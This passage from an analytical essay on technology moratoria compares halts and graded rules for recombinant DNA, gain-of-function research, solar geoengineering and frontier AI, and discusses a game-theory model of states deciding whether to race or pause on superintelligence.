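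When a halt is already in force, its supporters gain by preventing any vote. If they cannot prevent one, they need the vote to include the middle options, because a rule at 1 would beat the halt but a rule at 6 would beat the rule at 1. People who want few rules then gain from leaving those options out.

In a straight vote between 0 and 10, the default does not matter. A deciding voter who prefers 4 picks 0 because it is closer, and one who prefers 6 picks 10. An all-or-nothing vote therefore helps the side whose extreme is closer to the deciding voter's preference. If several people can make proposals and the deciding voter prefers 4, a rule at 4 beats every other rule, whatever the default.

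A moderate default weakens whoever writes the proposal. If a rule at 3 were already in force, the voter would accept only something between 3 and 5. Oregon provides evidence for this. Its school districts often had a default of zero or close to it until 1987, when the state began guaranteeing at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' power to use the default as a threat. Interim safety rules could limit a proposer's power in the same way when a technology is disputed. NIH had such rules from early 1975 while its committee wrote the full guidelines.

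The example leaves out repeated votes and uncertainty about what voters want, among other things. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a proposer who makes a series of offers, adjusting each to the result of the last vote. If proposals can vary in enough ways, she gets exactly what she wants, whatever the initial default. Rules on technology can vary in many ways, such as scope, scale and length, so control over the drafting may matter more than the default.

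Some moratoria are meant to change the default. Herzog and Parson studied twelve past moratoria, on subjects from Antarctic mining to human cloning, and distinguished those that manage risk, those that mark a position in a conflict of principle, and those that help with bargaining. A bargaining moratorium gives people who want to proceed a reason to negotiate. But its supporters should have their own rules ready, because the deciding voter will accept almost any alternative when the default is a halt.

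### Would rival states choose a moratorium?

A majority cannot impose a rule on two rival powers, so each must have its own reason to accept one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six co-authors work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would harm both states. Pausing means developing the technology with complete safety, so a state that pauses may still build it first.

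They set the value of winning safely at 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and losing control costs both states C. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and the outcome is fairly predictable, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time. If C is 5, meaning that losing control is five times as bad as winning is good, the average results for each state are:

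| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so a pause depends on trust. When C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If the loser of a safe race still got 30% of the prize, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so an agreement to share the benefits would make a moratorium easier to sustain. When one state is ahead, it has more reason to pause, and the state behind is more tempted to race.

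So a state can have a selfish reason to join a moratorium, and a fairly modest fear of disaster is enough if it trusts its rival. But the figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence with complete safety, and a pause that only reduced the risk would be worth less. The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so a safer race is also a slower one. As a result, if the risk drops from 15% to 5%, the higher of the two thresholds falls from about 8.9 to 5.2, even though a safer race ought to make pausing alone less attractive.

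The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, as evidence that governments are becoming more worried. Two of its co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such restrictions.

The states in the model can only pause or race. Roussel and his co-authors suggest adding a middle option in future work, such as continuing with more attention to safety. Under their formula, a middle option could undermine a moratorium that would otherwise hold. Suppose C is 2 and the rival pauses. A state gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so it pauses. If it could also take a small shortcut that carries a 5% risk, it would get 0.53, so it would take the shortcut. If both states do this, each gets 0.38, less than if both had paused.

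This is the strongest case for an all-or-nothing choice, because both states would gain if neither could take the shortcut. But leaving the shortcut out of the treaty removes it only if inspectors can detect a small one and the rival would treat it as a complete breach.

### Bright lines and graded rules

A bright line is a simple rule that makes violations easy to recognise. It works best when outsiders can see the activity. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections.

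A clear line between what is allowed and what is banned also suits activities that are dangerous even on a small scale. A single laboratory infection with a new, easily transmissible flu virus might be enough to start a pandemic. But Harvard's two kilograms of chalk dust could not have changed the climate, and regulators can set different rules for different amounts of dust.

A bright line also makes sense when the pressure to cheat is strong, because every extra category gives competitors something to argue about. Graded control works better when harm grows gradually with the scale of the activity, when people can learn from the lower levels before moving up, and when they accept someone's authority to sort the cases. Recombinant DNA research met most of these conditions. Researchers wanted NIH funding, and NIH could adjust the levels as evidence came in.

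These conditions can conflict. In AI, the pressure to cheat is strong, which favours a bright line, but the obvious one, a limit on computation, is hard to keep in place because developers need less computation every year to reach the same ability. Better ways of detecting breaches would therefore be more useful than a stricter limit. A few pathogen experiments may be unsafe even at a small scale, which also favours a bright line, but officials have struggled to define which experiments these are.

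Regulators can also use a bright line for part of a technology and grades for the rest, as NIH did in 1976.

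## Has two-way rhetoric helped or hindered the rules that followed?

When scientists or officials have halted specific experiments, written rules have followed, though sometimes years later. Broader demands have a weaker record. More than sixteen years after governments first called for restraint in solar geoengineering, it still has no general binding rules. But the four disputes also differed in who did the work, who paid for it, and how quickly anyone could measure the danger, so the breadth of the demands may not explain the difference in results.

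### What would count as help

A demand to halt a technology helps if the rules that follow arrive sooner, fit the risk better, last longer or earn more trust than the rules people would otherwise have written. These goals can conflict. The 2026 American policy on pathogen research took less than half as long to write as the one before it, but Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could be both too loose and too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

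The four cases cannot show how two-way rhetoric affected the rules that followed, because somebody demanded a halt in all of them, so there is no case without one for comparison. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely considered a few other examples, but found too few to judge the method of stopping, meeting and then proposing rules. The closest comparison is human reproductive cloning, where several countries and American states passed laws although Greely remembered no formal call from scientists for a moratorium. That comparison is imperfect, because Herzog and Parson count cloning among past moratoria.

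### How long the rules took

| | Who called for a halt | What it covered | Restart condition | Time until rules | Did the rules last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Eleven scientists acting for a national body | Two types of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to prevent spread | 23 months (interim rules after 7) | Yes, though NIH eased them in stages |
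| Gain-of-function research, October 2014 | US government | New federal money for some work on three viruses | A new federal policy | 38 months | Over seven years |
| Gain-of-function research, May 2025 | US president | Federally funded work on any harmful agent, if it met a vague test | A new policy, then agency guidance and a review board | 14 months for the policy | Too early to tell |
| Solar geoengineering, October 2010 | Members of the biodiversity convention | All but small studies in a controlled setting | An adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks | No general binding rules after 16 years | Not applicable |
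| Frontier AI, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months passing | No halt took place; California's law applied after 33 months | Too early to tell |

The first interval between a halt and the rules that followed ran from the letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 to the NIH guidelines of 23 June 1976. The second ran from 17 October 2014 to December 2017, and the third from the order of 5 May 2025 to the policy of 20 July 2026. Two smaller halts led to rules sooner. Cambridge's city council adopted its ordinance seven months after voting for a moratorium, and the US health department set conditions for funding flu experiments about thirteen months after researchers paused them.

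Halts tended to be shorter when the people who had stopped their own work also had to agree on the terms for restarting. The recombinant DNA halt lasted seven months and the flu researchers' pause a year. In 2014 and 2025, officials stopped other people's work and missed their own target dates, by more than two years the first time and about ten months the second. Officials lose little by missing a deadline, even when the delay means a researcher loses a grant or a job.

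Cambridge is an exception, because councillors halted other people's experiments and still finished quickly, with NIH's guidelines as a starting point.

Narrowness alone does not explain how quickly rules followed. The 2014 pause was narrow, yet its replacement took longer than any other completed policy in the table.

### Meetings with and without a halt

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 had no halted work to restart and produced only general principles. Nearly 200 experts had met there for five days in March 2010 to discuss geoengineering, with a similar result. According to Stanford Law School, their report recommended collective benefit, responsibility and liability, open research, repeated assessment, and public involvement. These principles are sensible, but they don't specify what equipment an experimenter should use.

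The biologists who met in 1975 had a halt to end and an agency preparing to write rules. NIH had created its advisory committee on 7 October 1974, less than eleven weeks after the letter. The later meetings had neither, so comparing them with the 1975 meeting cannot show whether the halt or the agency mattered more.

A halt can also give governments leverage over people who want to resume work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the advisory board recommended lifting the 2014 pause only after the health department had a framework for managing the risks, and the department followed that advice. Without a pause, virologists would have had less reason to accept another layer of review, since many thought existing rules were good enough.

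The leverage works only if the condition for restarting addresses the danger. The 2014 pause was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" produced a policy, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The pause could therefore end without an answer to the scientific question.

### Does an extreme demand make a moderate one look reasonable?

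Campaigners for a total ban sometimes hope to make strict regulation look moderate by comparison. Sociologists call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank, and several teams have tested whether it helps the moderates.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Each person read about one activist group and then about a more moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

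Support for the moderate group was higher when another group used radical tactics, averaging 73.2 compared with 69.3 when the other group did not. An experiment on animal rights found a smaller rise, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a different scale. Radical aims made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment.

People who want to ban gene splicing, geoengineering or advanced AI have mostly used letters, motions and draft treaties, so the closest match in the climate experiment is a peaceful first group with a radical aim. Support for the moderate group averaged 70.2 in that case, compared with 68.4 when the peaceful first group had a moderate aim. With that many participants, a gap of 1.8 could easily be chance. The radical aim also lowered support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support was 2.53 for a group that wanted to end all use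 of animal products and 4.46 for one that wanted better conditions on farms.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured finding an effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, people may hear from the two groups weeks apart, and opponents can present both groups as the same people.

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied the campaign in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. According to Social Change Lab, the research organisation behind the study, YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew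 more also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

People who noticed the protests did not become more favourable to climate policies. Overall support for such policies rose, but the researchers said the likely reason was a UN climate conference held at the same time. The researchers also could not choose who noticed the protests, so they could not rule out other differences between those who did and those who did not.

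Other experiments have had less encouraging results:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 people in France. Blocking transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for climate policies and did not help a more moderate group.
- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, showed 485 people invented news stories about a British university's catering and 455 people stories about American fracking. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the first experiment. In the second, it reduced support for the radicals.
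- Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists but did not reduce support for the wider cause.

A radical flank sometimes helps moderates, but the effect is small and seems to depend on disruptive tactics. These studies also measured support for campaign groups and existing policies, while the claim about technology is that a proposed ban makes a graded rule more acceptable. A pollster could test that claim by showing half of a sample a call to ban AI development, then asking everyone about the same safety standards.

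### What the 2023 letter changed

The letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training drew more than 30,000 signatures but did not produce a pause. Its effect on public opinion is harder to judge. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which about 60% of Americans supported the pause, and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, but there are no matching figures from before the letter. The public was also reacting to ChatGPT, which was four months old when the letter appeared, and to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter.

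Several government actions followed the letter within months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This at least partly matched the letter, which had called for tracking highly capable systems and large amounts of computing power. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The letter may have made both easier to arrange, but officials may also have been responding to the new products themselves and to the statement on extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed two months after the letter.

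The European Union's AI Act is weaker evidence of influence, because the European Commission had already proposed it in 2021. California's law came later and does not require a halt. Biden's order lasted only fifteen months.

The questionnaire in *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked experts who signed the letter whether they had expected the attention it received and whether they were satisfied with the public's reaction. Their answers can show what they wanted, but not whether the letter changed a law.

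The letter also deepened a division among researchers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that nearly all of the letter's critics thought it neglected the harms AI was already causing, and that many researchers in AI ethics were angry. Some objected that company executives who signed could have paused their own work. That complaint applies better to the later extinction statement, which the heads of three leading laboratories signed. *Measuring the Machine* refers to both documents as "the Pause letters", though the later one did not propose a pause.

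### When stronger proposals crowd out modest ones

The clearest evidence that all-or-nothing argument can block rules comes from Congress in the 1970s. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had his staff draft a modest bill to set temporary federal rules for recombinant DNA and override local ones. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says more ambitious proposals quickly displaced it. Congress could not agree on how strict to be, and none of the bills passed.

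The effect lasted, and fifty years after the first guidelines a company can still fall outside them. The replacement that NIH proposed in August 2026 would bind any institution that receives NIH money, even on projects that others fund, but not institutions that receive none. NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage those institutions to comply voluntarily.

Congress mostly argued about how strict the law should be and whether cities could set stricter rules, so the debate was not simply about whether to halt the research or let it proceed freely. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them more easily. He was probably right, since NIH later revised them often.

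Both sides of the geoengineering debate are blocking rules, as they did in the UN Environment Assembly. Talati and Peterson (2025), in *The Solar Geoengineering Debate is Breaking Down*, make a similar complaint about the United States. By March 2025, lawmakers in more than 25 states had introduced bills to ban or severely restrict the technology's use, some of which also covered research. Others wanted to deregulate the field or let companies develop it quickly.

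Talati and Peterson, who run an organisation that promotes deliberation on the subject, think there are strong arguments for a carefully written agreement not to use the technology. But they worry that crude bans will stop public research while companies or armed forces carry on in private. Bills are easy to introduce, but by May 2026 only four states had banned experiments, so the nationwide shutdown they feared had not happened.

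Sometimes a middle option disappears for practical reasons. In 2012, a plan to publish the H5N1 papers with details removed proved impractical, and more moderate language would not have saved it. The American advisory board then had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

### Did the work go elsewhere?

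Opponents of strict rules often predict that research will move to private companies or other countries. The best-documented example is Walter Gilbert's attempt to make human insulin in bacteria, which American rules required him to do in a P4 laboratory. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes flying to England with students, postdoctoral researchers and "a laboratory in a kit". The group worked for a month at Porton Down, a British germ warfare establishment, changing their clothes and showering on the way in and out, but the attempt failed.

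Gilbert complied with the precautions by moving his experiment to a laboratory that could meet them, because such laboratories were scarce at home. The DNA Learning Center blames a "moratorium" in the late 1970s, but the halt had ended long before then, so people have come to remember graded containment as a ban.

The rules also pushed work towards a safer method. Yi describes how Herbert Boyer, who had founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to use a P4 laboratory and had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects, so he hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch. The NIH rules were strict about natural human DNA because a random piece might contain something dangerous, and a gene assembled by chemists did not carry that risk. Genentech's team reported making another human hormone, somatostatin, in December 1977 and produced insulin the following September. One of the chemists,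 Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". A total ban would have removed this incentive because it would have forbidden the safer experiment too.

In January 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, began cloning rat insulin DNA with a plasmid that he thought was approved, although NIH had not yet certified it. The team learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones into March, and later destroyed them. The mistake shows a drawback of graded rules, which are easier to misread than a ban. But the team's decision to continue after discovering the breach seems to reflect competitive pressure more than confusion.

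Regulation short of a halt can also make research more expensive. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues that counted papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of funding, before and after the United States tightened controls on dangerous agents in 2002. The study used *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a comparison.

| | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
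|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella* leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Some of that increase is probably not due to the rules, because funding surged after the September 2001 attacks. The study also did not separate the cost of compliance from changes in the kind of research people did. The total number of papers rose, so the controls did not drive scientists out of the field.

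Evidence that scientists left because of the 2014 pause is mostly anecdotal. The NZ Herald reports that a flu researcher named Sutton, who had just finished bird flu studies, told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. One person's doubts cannot show how many others left, or what they would have achieved had they stayed.

In solar geoengineering, Stardust raised its money after Harvard ended its outdoor experiment. That timing fits the prediction but does not confirm it. Investors may have seen an opening because public research was weak, or they may have expected governments to buy cooling as the planet warmed. In AI, the 2023 letter did not stop any work, so it could not have displaced any. Warnings that a pause would give China the lead may well be right, but they rest on predictions of how companies and governments would behave.

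### Hardened positions

Positions hardened most over gain-of-function research, but calls for a halt were not the main cause. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, argues that the fight over the origins of COVID-19 drew a long-running dispute among specialists into the culture wars. The funding pause that began in 2014 had ended without making the subject a test of party loyalty.

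The Just Stop Oil survey offers a hint that confrontation can polarise. Greater awareness of the protesters went with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not. Social Change Lab found this pattern clearly when it compared people's overall awareness, but the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance when it looked only at how awareness had changed during the campaign. People who disliked climate policies may therefore have started out paying a different kind of attention to the protesters.

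Mistrust can also ease when more people take part in decisions. In 1978 the health secretary had NIH add people from outside science to the committee that oversaw recombinant DNA. According to the National Library of Medicine, Fredrickson worried that they would not understand the technology, but he later decided that they had helped calm the politics. The evidence on safety had also improved by then, so the new members were not the only reason the politics calmed.

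### Other reasons the outcomes differed

One explanation is that some people were easier to bind than others. Recombinant DNA researchers followed the NIH guidelines partly out of professional obligation and partly because they feared losing their grants. Flu researchers also depended on federal money, so a funding pause could stop their work. AI companies pay for their own training, so governments can't stop it by withdrawing grants. The biodiversity convention's decision on geoengineering is not legally binding.

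Even in the 1970s, there were ways to make companies follow the rules. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the voluntary halt. Two years later Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors, said the university would require commercial licensees to follow the NIH rules. Yi sees little evidence that such licences controlled the races that followed. The National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories to comply. That claim seems too strong, because Fredrickson told a senator at the time that he did not know how careful companies were.

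The number of participants does not explain much. The 2014 pause affected few projects, yet the rules on that research have been the least stable of the four. A handful of companies lead AI development, and they have not agreed to stop together. Small numbers make talks easier, but each participant also knows that its refusal alone would prevent or end a pause.

Money affected the rules more than two-way rhetoric did. When the recombinant DNA letter appeared, hardly anyone was making money from gene splicing, so scientists could afford a seven-month halt. Genentech began in 1976 with only $100,000 of venture capital. By the late 1970s, commercial competition was creating pressure to loosen the rules and, at times, to break them. AI companies had far more to lose from a halt in 2023. But gain-of-function research has little commercial value, and its rules still kept changing, so low commercial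 stakes do not guarantee stable rules.

How quickly scientists could measure the risk fits the four cases better. Within three years of the 1974 letter, specialists had agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless, and tests with a mouse virus soon supported them. Yi adds that the discovery of introns also helped NIH relax its rules. Introns are stretches within many animal genes that the cell has to cut out of the gene's message before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a random animal gene was less likely to make anything harmful in them.

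Nobody could quickly find out how dangerous enhanced flu viruses, decades of artificial cooling or advanced AI would be. People who still disagree about the danger have little reason to accept each other's rules, however they phrase their demands.

The principles probably became enforceable because an agency was ready to write rules. NIH paid for most of the American work on recombinant DNA and had experts who understood it, and several leading scientists, including Watson and Cohen, publicly asked it for a common standard. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also funded. His objection had little effect in the 1970s, when reassuring evidence soon emerged, but became much more damaging after 2017, when NIH chose which of its own pathogen projects faced outside review.

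The best reading is that both kinds of biology got written rules because of NIH's role, and that the recombinant DNA rules alone became stable because the risks of that research were easy to measure. Both explanations are based on the same four cases, examined after the fact, and a pandemic also affected one of them. On this reading, a call to halt can lead to rules sooner when an agency is ready to write them, as in 1974. It does much less without such an agency, and it cannot supply the evidence that later persuades people to keep the rules.
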